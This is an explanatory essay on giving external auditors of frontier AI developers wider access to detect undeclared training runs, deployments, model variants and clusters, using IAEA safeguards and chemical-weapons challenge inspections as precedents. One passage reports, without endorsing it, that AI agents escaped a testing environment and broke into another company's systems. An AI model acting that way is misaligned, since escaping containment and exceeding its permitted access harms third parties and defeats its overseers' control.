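# Layered access rights for external auditors of frontier AI developers

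## Why auditing declared systems is not enough

Layered access gives an inspector routine access to whatever the inspected party has declared and, in certain circumstances, a wider right to look for things the party should have declared but did not. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, has moved towards this arrangement since the early 1990s. The treaty banning chemical weapons and some branches of commercial regulation also have versions of it. Governments, researchers and AI companies are now arguing over how much outsiders should see inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and layered access is one possible answer.

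### Developers, auditors and what an auditor sees

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An external auditor is an outside person or body that checks a developer's claims or practices. Many current auditors are evaluators, whose main work is testing models. They give a model questions or staged scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In late September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

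In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine a company's models, the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors would run tests on models, read training logs and incident reports, interview staff, and find out which computing sites the company uses and for what.

Access to a model also varies in depth. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access covers all the internal workings, including the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Much of the dispute about auditors has been about depth. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much depth helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and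 varied each network's size, how many queries it could make and how far into a model it could see. Access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer passing off a model's response to one input as its response to another. But extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than extra access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people.

In all of these experiments, the auditor starts with access to the model that needs auditing. An outside auditor of a real company cannot assume this, because even full white-box access to every model on a list does not let the auditor examine a model missing from the list.

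### Correctness and completeness

A declared system is a model, training run, deployment or computing site that the developer has reported to the auditor. Together, these reports form the developer's declaration, which can be incorrect (it states something false) or incomplete (it omits something relevant).

The two terms come from nuclear safeguards. Inspectors used to concentrate on declared material at declared facilities. In 1993 the IAEA set out to get better at checking completeness too, which led to the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. It proposes that companies declare the large computing clusters they own and how they use them, and that a verifier check both that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no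 undeclared large-scale uses. If both checks succeed, all large-scale uses follow the rules. The first check alone can only show that the declared uses do.

Baseline access is an auditor's routine access to declared systems and records, used mainly to check that the declarations are correct. Wider access is a right to go beyond the declared list to check that it is complete. A trigger is an event or evidence that allows the auditor to use wider access, such as a whistleblower's report or electricity use at a data centre that the declared work cannot explain.

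A small calculation shows why more baseline access cannot stand in for wider access. Suppose a developer hands over a long list of items and 2% of them are faulty. The auditor picks 150 at random and checks each one properly. Each pick has a 98% chance of landing on a sound item, so the chance that all 150 picks are sound is 0.98^150, or about 5%. The auditor finds at least one faulty item with probability

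1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95.

This calculation assumes the picks are independent. On a list of 1,000 items, with no item picked twice, the figure is slightly higher, about 96%, so a modest sample of 150 works well either way. But if the developer left one further item off the list, the auditor has no chance of finding it by sampling this list, even after checking all 1,000 items.

A clean sample of declared systems might be indirect evidence that the list is complete, since a company that keeps careful records probably forgets fewer things. This inference is weakest in the case that matters most, when a developer is deliberately hiding a system, because that developer has good reason to keep the rest of the list free of errors.

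Financial auditors know this problem well. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US board that oversees auditors of listed companies (the PCAOB), covers it under "nonsampling risk". An auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement because the procedure was wrong for the purpose. In the standard's example, confirming the customer debts on a company's books will not reliably reveal debts that were never recorded. The remedy is to sample from a different source that contains the missing items. An auditor who suspects unrecorded sales can start from shipping documents and trace them to the sales ledger, and one who suspects unrecorded purchases can start from later cash payments.

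For an AI developer, the equivalent of the shipping documents might be chip delivery records, electricity bills or cloud invoices. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one such method, compute accounting, in which a developer shows that its reported jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. This method depends on a complete list of data centres, so the auditor needs a source for that list other than the developer.

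### Four kinds of undeclared activity

Compute means the specialised chips used for AI and the calculations they perform, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, the chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's weights step by step to improve its outputs. Running the finished model, called inference, normally leaves the weights unchanged and calculates a response to each request. One response takes very little compute compared with a large training run, but the total becomes large when millions of people use the model or when a company uses thousands of copies for its own research. The same chips can often do either job, so an inspector who finds a busy cluster does not yet know whether it is training a model or running one.

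Undeclared activity is relevant work or equipment that the developer had a duty to report to the auditor and did not. The IAEA likewise counts an activity as undeclared only where the state had a duty to declare it, according to the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary. Where an AI developer has such a duty, the list it gives the auditor can fall short in at least four ways.

An unreported training run is the clearest example of what an audit of declared systems can miss. Suppose a developer reports three large runs for the year but also carried out a fourth, which lasted five weeks in the same data centre and appears in the usage log as small experiments. The auditor carefully tests the models from the three reported runs and never learns that a fourth model exists.

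A company may not report that it uses a model internally. For example, it might finish a model, decide not to sell it, and use it to write code for its own engineers, with permission to change the company's systems. The auditor's list, which covers only products on sale, would omit it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may not know about such deployments by default, even though a major one could add disproportionately to the company's overall risk.

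Developers also keep many variants of each model: snapshots from different points in training, research versions, previews for partners, and versions adapted for one customer. An auditor might find that the public chatbot reliably refuses dangerous requests, while a single large customer has an unlisted version trained not to refuse them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for mistaking a favourable finding about one system for a finding about the company. Making such a version may take little compute, so a check for large-scale computing alone could easily miss it.

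The last kind of omission is an unreported cluster. A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one job. For example, a developer might declare its two data centres but not the several thousand chips that a subsidiary rents from a cloud company abroad. Unreported clusters can also be inside data centres that inspectors already know about, and Baker and colleagues distinguish these from clusters that stand alone. An unreported cluster can contain any of the other omissions, so it is the most useful kind for someone who wants to hide a whole programme.

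How an auditor could find undeclared activity depends partly on where it takes place. Nuclear inspectors have separate objectives for detecting undeclared production at declared facilities and undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the state. An unreported training run on declared machines leaves traces in power use, logs and staff members' memories, at a site the auditor may already have a right to visit. If the run takes place on a cluster at an unknown location, the auditor must find the cluster first.

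Any of the four can happen by oversight. A research team might start an experiment below the reporting threshold and not update the form when the experiment grows. A company might buy a smaller firm and forget to add its chips to the register. Both still count as undeclared activities, because the definition does not depend on motive.

Motive affects which checks work. A developer that made a mistake will usually correct it when asked, so interviews and comparisons between records should catch a good share of honest omissions. A developer that is deliberately hiding something studies the checks and evades the weakest. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that a verification regime is about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part is. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. They expect audits at the lower two levels to detect some errors but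 to be less likely to detect fraud, and they list undisclosed training runs among the things that audits at either level cannot detect.

An auditor who finds a gap may not know at first whether it is a mistake or a deliberate omission. Compute that a company cannot account for could mean that its managers have lost track of their own projects or that they are misleading the auditor. The difference matters because one deliberate omission is a reason to doubt the entries on the list that looked sound. The PCAOB similarly tells financial auditors that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader look at the possible implications.

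### Companies and states

When AI developers give outsiders access to non-public information today, they usually do it under a contract that defines what the outsiders can examine. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Under one of them, the evaluation group METR will begin with a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the terms. They include no promise to list every run, so another large run would be out of scope rather than undeclared. Transluce, another of the four, can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Three safety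 researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. They are hardly neutral, but an auditor who sees only approved material has no direct way to test whether it is complete.

The outside inquiry into a breach in July 2026 had comparable limits. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

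National law can replace a negotiated agreement with a legal duty. A legislature could require developers to report every training run above a certain size, penalize omissions, and give a regulator or an approved auditor the right to check. A company that refused would have to defend its refusal in court.

A state under a treaty, by contrast, has consented to inspection, has no police force above it, and answers mainly to other states if it refuses entry. It can also hide things in ways a company can't, through its intelligence services, for example, or its power to punish whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even in this harder case, against a state determined to hide a violation. Lessons from treaty inspection therefore need adjusting before anyone applies them to a company, which is less able to hide things but whose auditors, working under contract, have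 much less authority than treaty inspectors.

### Four views of how auditors should get access

Some people would have developers and auditors negotiate the terms of access, and expect pressure from customers, insurers and investors to make that access deeper and broader over time. Brundage and colleagues mostly argue for this approach, though they also want governments to help set standards and expect the highest level of assurance to need government involvement. The approach also includes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period with some of the access its staff have.

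Others want access rights written into law, because a developer that grants access can also narrow it. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) worried that without agreed standards and legislation, companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

Inspection of compute starts from the chips. Frontier training needs thousands of them for months, and they are physical objects that someone has to make, sell, house and power. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually use these facts to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but they add that many of the necessary technologies do not yet exist or have not been subjected to serious attempts to defeat them.

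The remaining view is that the nuclear model may not transfer to AI. Nuclear inspectors follow materials that have a limited range of uses and can leave physical traces. AI chips are commercial goods that also serve science and ordinary business. Their owners can move them, rent them out by the hour, or switch them from a permitted job to a forbidden one by loading different software. A sceptic can accept everything above about missing items and still think that auditors with a right to search for them would find very little.

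## How nuclear inspectors gained the right to look for undeclared activity

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, which gives inspectors their baseline access. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153 after its document number. Under it, a state accepts checks on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, so that the IAEA can verify that none of it goes into weapons.

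### Checking what a state has declared

The state first reports its nuclear material and describes the design of its facilities. Inspectors then check the report on site. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, distinguishes ad hoc inspections, which test the first report and any changes since, from routine inspections, which verify later declarations. Inspectors also compare each plant with its design information to confirm that the information is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the plant.

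The core of the work is material accountancy, which is bookkeeping backed by measurement. For one part of a plant over one period, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should then hold 510 kg. If measurement finds 508 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. Inspectors then have to judge whether measurement error could explain the 2 kg.

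That judgement is hard at a large plant. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state might need for a first bomb. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2025) also aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

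Seals and cameras save inspectors from having to measure everything again at each visit. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last measurement, and a camera records whether anyone has moved it. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA had nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals.

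These methods test well whether a state's declaration is correct, but they test only in part whether it is complete, because they start from the state's own list. Accountancy can reveal that someone has removed declared uranium from a declared plant, perhaps to feed a secret one, but it cannot reveal a separate chain of mines and plants whose uranium never entered the accounts. Routine inspectors also had access only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities, so they could not enter the building next door.

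The drafters had meant safeguards to cover undeclared material as well as declared material. The second paragraph of the IAEA template gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. But inspectors had few means of doing this.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made it accept far more intrusive inspection, and inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad where the IAEA regularly checked declared reactor fuel. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections and that this failure drove policymakers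 to strengthen the system.

INFCIRC/153 already allowed some wider access. If the IAEA considers a state's information inadequate for its task, it can request a special inspection, which may extend to places the state has not declared. North Korea became a test of this power. In 1992 it reported that it had once separated a small amount of plutonium. The IAEA took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and their composition suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, in different years, so it might have had plutonium that it had not declared. American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like concealed stores of nuclear waste, and samples from that waste might have settled the question.

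In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. In April the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The two cases exposed different weaknesses. In Iraq, inspectors had missed the hidden programme altogether. In North Korea, they found the discrepancy with the help of another state's satellites, but could not follow it up without publicly accusing the government. Inspectors will use a power rarely and late if using it requires such an accusation.

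The IAEA began a set of reforms in 1993 and could carry out some of them under existing agreements. Others required new legal authority, which the Board supplied in May 1997 by approving the model text of the Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, according to an IAEA booklet on the strengthened system.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

According to an IAEA leaflet, states choose whether to conclude a Protocol, but it binds them once it enters into force. The first new obligation is to declare more. Declarations under INFCIRC/153 mostly cover nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, but under the Protocol a state must also report on the surrounding industry, including work that involves no nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* lists nuclear fuel cycle research, every stage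 of the cycle from uranium mines to waste, and the manufacture and export of nuclear-related equipment. A state must also describe each building on its nuclear sites and outline its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

Two annexes to the Model Additional Protocol define part of what states must report. Mayhew (2023) counts them among the tools for assuring that nothing is undeclared (*The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*). The first covers manufacturing activities, such as making the spinning tubes of enrichment centrifuges. The second covers equipment and materials whose export a state must report. Export reports give the IAEA a source of information outside the importing state, much as shipping documents give a financial auditor a source outside the sales ledger.

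A state has 180 days from the Protocol's entry into force to make its first declaration, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration's fact sheet *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020). It then reports exports every quarter and updates everything else by 15 May each year. Even if nothing has changed, it must submit a "null declaration". A government that leaves something out has therefore made a false statement, and can't easily claim that it wasn't asked for the information.

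The second new obligation is to allow complementary access, the Protocol's term for visits beyond routine inspection. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists three purposes for these visits: to assure that there are no undeclared material or activities, to resolve a question about whether the state's information is correct and complete, and to confirm that a closed facility is out of use. The permitted purpose depends on the place.

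| Place | What justifies a visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear site, uranium mine or other declared place with nuclear material | Selective checks for undeclared material and activities; inspectors need no prior suspicion | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| Another declared place, such as a factory for centrifuge parts | A question or inconsistency in the state's information | 24 hours |
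| A closed facility | Confirming that it is out of use | 24 hours |
| Any other place the IAEA names | A question or inconsistency that environmental samples from the place could help resolve | 24 hours |

Inspectors thus need the least justification where the state has most obviously invited them in. On a nuclear site, they can pick a building simply because they have not seen it lately, but further from declared nuclear work they need a specific question. Before requesting access because of such a question, the IAEA must normally give the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. If the state cannot provide access to a place in the second or fourth row, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in some other way.

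Article 4 also provides that the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the expanded declaration. Inspectors may not work through the list building by building, as they might with a stock of uranium, so they must choose where to go. This protects states from a second round of routine inspections. It also makes visits harder to predict, which helps inspectors who are looking for something hidden. But because they make only a small number of visits, the IAEA depends more on good information to choose the right places.

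The two-hour rule limits the time available to hide evidence. If inspectors at a declared reactor had to wait a day to see the workshop across the road, someone could empty it first. Two hours leave much less time to move heavy equipment and almost no chance of cleaning every surface.

In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with cloths, and laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. The isotopes (atoms of the same element that differ in mass) in a uranium particle can show whether someone enriched the uranium and how far. Sampling a wide area to find an unknown site is a separate measure that requires the Board's approval.

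A state that worries inspectors will learn things unrelated to nuclear weapons can request managed access, under which it and the IAEA agree on limits to protect commercial secrets, safety, physical security, or information that would help someone build a bomb. For example, staff might cover a control panel or keep inspectors to a particular route. The limits must still allow inspectors to establish credibly that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Chemical weapons inspectors work under similar arrangements during challenge inspections.

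Many of the places the Protocol covers belong to private companies. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security passes the IAEA's notice on to the owner, who must identify any national security information or export-controlled technology before the visit. If the owner does not consent, the Bureau seeks a warrant. Bureau officials accompany the inspectors throughout the visit.

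The American Protocol is weaker than the model because it excludes activities of direct national security significance and lets the United States decide when and where to use managed access (NTI, 2021). The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so the American Protocol serves mainly to help the IAEA improve its methods for use elsewhere.

### The broader conclusion

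For a state that has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the strongest finding the IAEA can normally reach is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If an Additional Protocol is also in force, the agency can find that *all* nuclear material did, which it calls the broader conclusion. To reach it, analysts must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. They draw on the state's declarations, inspection results, samples, satellite images, trade data and published research.

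How much this finding is worth depends on how likely inspectors were to notice a hidden programme. Suppose there is a 5% chance beforehand that a state has one, and that inspectors would detect half of such programmes and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden programme is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

If inspectors would detect 90% of such programmes, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The real probabilities are unknown, so the broader conclusion is a professional judgement that a thorough search found nothing.

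The judgement affects routine inspection. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but a state cannot use it in a bomb without a reprocessing plant to separate it. If the IAEA has good reason to believe a state has no secret reprocessing plant, stolen spent fuel is a less urgent danger, and the agency can extend its target for detecting the theft from three months to a year. The agency calls the combined arrangement integrated safeguards. In 2024, 71 of the 75 states with a broader conclusion were under it, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. The IAEA (2014) has defended tailoring its work to each state on similar grounds, arguing that inspectors should pursue technical objectives instead of mechanically repeating activities, and do no more than effective safeguards require.

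A government that accepts the wider layer of access, with more searching questions about its whole nuclear programme, can therefore get fewer routine visits to its declared plants. But this exchange depends on inspectors still being able to verify declared material. In a statement to the Board, the EU regretted that the IAEA had again been unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, because circumstances beyond Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some material the country had previously declared. The inspectors had found no sign of a proliferation concern.

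### How many states have accepted it

According to the IAEA, 136 states had an Additional Protocol in force in January 2021, and 141 did in March 2023. By 30 June 2025 the total was 144, including 138 states that also had comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to the agency's report to its 2025 General Conference.

States with both agreements do not automatically receive the broader conclusion. For 2025, the IAEA drew it for 75 of 138 such states, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad on the agency's annual findings. For the other 63, the agency could vouch only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared activity. For 2024, the IAEA reported drawing the broader conclusion for 75 of 137 states with both agreements.

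Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, Xinhua reported. That total combines different kinds of visit, so it does not show how often inspectors used complementary access. Frequent use would not necessarily be a good sign, since the Protocol requires inspectors to be selective.

### Iran

Iran began applying its Protocol provisionally in January 2016, under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store.

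In 2019, the IAEA questioned Iran about possible undeclared material and activities under both the safeguards agreement and the Protocol. In 2019 and 2020, its inspectors had complementary access to three undeclared locations, Turquzabad, Varamin and "Marivan", the IAEA (2025) reported. The inspectors found man-made uranium particles at all three. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the IAEA Board that Iran had also tried to sanitise the locations.

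Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021, at its parliament's direction and after almost three years of American sanctions. Complementary access ended, although the comprehensive safeguards agreement remained binding and routine inspection continued. The questions about the undeclared locations remained unresolved. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully on these questions amounted to non-compliance, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Access under the Protocol had produced physical evidence within about a year of the first questions, but the formal finding took six years.

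Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that national law could not create obligations for the IAEA and that the safeguards agreement remained in force (IAEA, 2025). By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025), but Iran gave them no reports on the damaged ones and no access to them (IAEA, 2026). The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026, the month a new war began (IAEA, 2026).

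Inspectors' access in Iran has barely recovered. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month. In a report dated 13 November, the IAEA stated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged facilities until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

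The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. This stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month, but it has been unable to track the stock for about 18 months. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that a failure to verify the material is not evidence that it has been diverted.

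The same article describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began that day. Inspectors have never been inside, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, so the declaration has been of little use to them.

### Does the Protocol work?

The case for the Additional Protocol rests mainly on a comparison with the older system. Baker finds that the older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. He knows of no major failure under comprehensive agreements combined with Additional Protocols. He also thinks it is politically much easier to investigate a suspect site under a Protocol, which addresses the difficulty the IAEA faced in North Korea. The U.S. Senate committee that examined the American Protocol also expected that more information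 and access would help inspectors detect secret weapons programmes.

This record is encouraging but hard to interpret. A programme that nobody has discovered would not appear in it. States also choose whether to accept a Protocol, and a government planning a secret programme has a reason to refuse. Some of the difference between states with a Protocol and states without one may therefore be due to which governments chose to join.

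Sceptics emphasise that access depends on the state's consent. Iran's parliament decided to end complementary access, and the Board's later resolutions have not restored it. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) contains a June 2026 statement in which France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that Iran was still ignoring calls to apply the Protocol. Inspectors cannot force entry, but they can report a refusal, and other states then decide whether the government will face consequences.

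Inspectors also depend on intelligence from states. Baker describes how they look for undeclared facilities by combining their own limited information with voluntary tips from national agencies that have spies and satellites. North Korea's suspected waste sites and Turquzabad both came to public attention through states hostile to the government concerned. Such states choose what to pass on, and may be mistaken or have motives of their own. The IAEA can reduce this dependence by collecting its own evidence, including the more than 2,800 commercial satellite images it acquired in 2025, but someone still has to decide which places to photograph.

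These objections limit what the Protocol can do, but it is still better than the older system. A tip from a foreign intelligence service is only an allegation until someone independent can check it. Complementary access let inspectors check such tips at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and the particles they found were much harder to dismiss than an accusation by Israel.

### Why the material helps the inspector

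The design also benefits from the physics of nuclear weapons. Uranium and plutonium have mass, so inspectors can weigh them and balance the books, and a weapon takes a lot of raw material. Natural uranium contains about 0.71% uranium-235, while weapons designers usually want about 90%. If an enrichment plant discards waste that still contains 0.3%, the natural uranium it needs for each kilogram of product is

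(90 − 0.3) / (0.71 − 0.3) ≈ 219 kg.

One significant quantity at 90% enrichment is about 28 kg of uranium, which takes roughly six tonnes of natural uranium to produce. A state has to mine or import the natural uranium, convert it into a gas and enrich it, and each step gives inspectors another chance to notice the activity.

Processing also leaves traces that can last for years. The IAEA assessed that Iran had used Varamin for uranium work until about 2003, and inspectors still found particles there in 2020. Enriched uranium is especially revealing because its mix of isotopes does not occur in ordinary soil or rock.

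Finally, weapons material has to pass through a few kinds of facility, because a state must either enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel. Both require specialised equipment that relatively few companies make. Centrifuges have made enrichment easier to hide, since a small plant can fit inside an ordinary-looking building and uses little electricity. Even so, the declared nuclear industry is small enough for one agency to monitor. The IAEA's field verifications in 2025 covered just over 1,400 facilities and other locations worldwide.

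## Challenge and unannounced inspections in other fields

Chemical inspectors lack some of the advantages that the IAEA has with uranium, because the same plant, and often the same substance, can be used to make an ordinary product or a weapon. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. AI chips pose a similar problem, so in this respect chemical inspection is a closer precedent for AI than nuclear safeguards are.

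The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the convention.

### Routine inspection of chemical plants

The Convention groups chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no civilian use. Schedule 3 contains chemicals such as phosgene, which factories make in bulk for plastics. Companies above certain thresholds report to their own government, which sends the OPCW a declaration every year. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the duty to declare begins at 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes. Most but not all declared industrial facilities are open to inspection, according to DESNZ (2016), the British government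 department responsible for implementing the treaty.

The minimum notice for a routine inspection is 48 hours for Schedule 2 plants and five days for Schedule 3 plants. According to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, staff first brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the site, its safety rules and its confidential areas. Inspectors then have a right to unimpeded access to the plant site, within the limits of their mandate and any agreement covering the facility, and can question staff and read records.

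Routine inspectors also look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, especially those on Schedule 1. Baseline access therefore helps a little in checking whether declarations are complete, but only at sites that have already been declared.

### The challenge inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not. The requesting state must explain its concern and provide the information behind it, and the accused state must let the inspectors in. The OPCW cannot start a challenge inspection itself, whereas the IAEA decides when to ask for complementary access.

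The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Blocking requires three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected can take part in the decision. If the Council doesn't reach 31 votes in time, the inspection goes ahead.

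An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the detailed timetable. Most of the deadlines start when the inspection team arrives at its point of entry into the country.

| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
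| 24 hours after arrival | Talks at the point of entry about the site's boundary end |
| 36 hours after arrival | The team reaches the boundary |
| 108 hours after arrival | The team has access inside |

With the minimum notice, a state can keep inspectors out of a site for five days (12 + 108 = 120 hours) after learning that they want to see it.

Much of this time is for arguing about the boundary. The accuser draws a boundary at least 10 metres outside any building. The accused state can propose a different one, but it has to contain the whole original area, so the state can't use it to exclude a building. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the accused state's boundary becomes final. The state can therefore gain time by disputing the accuser's boundary.

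While they wait, inspectors can work in a band 50 metres wide around the outside of the site. They can photograph traffic, take air and soil samples, and check departing vehicles under managed access. They may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. This gap is tolerable when inspectors are looking for a tank of nerve agent, but it would be serious if someone could carry the evidence out on a hard drive.

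Inside the site, the state can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, and limit laboratory tests to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. Wherever it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing relevant is there. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

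The permitted protections include logging off computer systems. In a chemical plant, this hides commercial secrets while leaving the pipes and tanks in view, but in a data centre it could hide most of what the inspectors came to see.

Access is faster at most declared chemical plants. The team must reach the boundary within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and can then spend at most three hours on briefing and planning before entering. Including the minimum notice period, the limit for entry is 39 hours. The treaty therefore gives inspectors their slowest access at undeclared sites, where a violator would have the most to remove.

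### Why no state has used it

No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, 24 years after the treaty took effect, and no request has come to light since.

One explanation is that the power can deter cheating without being used, because a government has less reason to build a secret plant if inspectors can go anywhere. The drafters expected routine and challenge inspections to reinforce each other. A government that cheated would have to keep banned work out of declared plants, which inspectors visit regularly, and would then risk a challenge inspection at any other site.

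The rival explanation is that a challenge carries too much political risk for the accuser. It is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused government had five days to clean up the site, a guilty government can claim that the inspectors cleared it. The Council then reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider making it pay some of the cost. The accused state may also respond with a challenge of its own.

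Both explanations predict that the power would go unused, so its disuse alone can't show which is right. Cases in which a government accused another member of cheating are more informative. The accuser believed that deterrence had failed, so a challenge was the obvious next step. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's first five years but never asked for an inspection.

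Syria is a stronger example. On 14 April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites in response to a chemical attack in Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Syria's ally Russia could not have blocked an inspection alone, because that takes 31 votes. Suspicions about Syria's declaration were also well founded. The old government had declared 27 sites, but after it fell in December 2024 the OPCW suspected there might be more than 100.

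States also had a less confrontational option. The OPCW's director-general can set up a fact-finding mission when there are serious allegations of chemical weapons use (International Peace Institute, 2017), and the OPCW investigated Douma this way. But these missions respond to an attack, so they are no substitute for a search for hidden stocks or factories.

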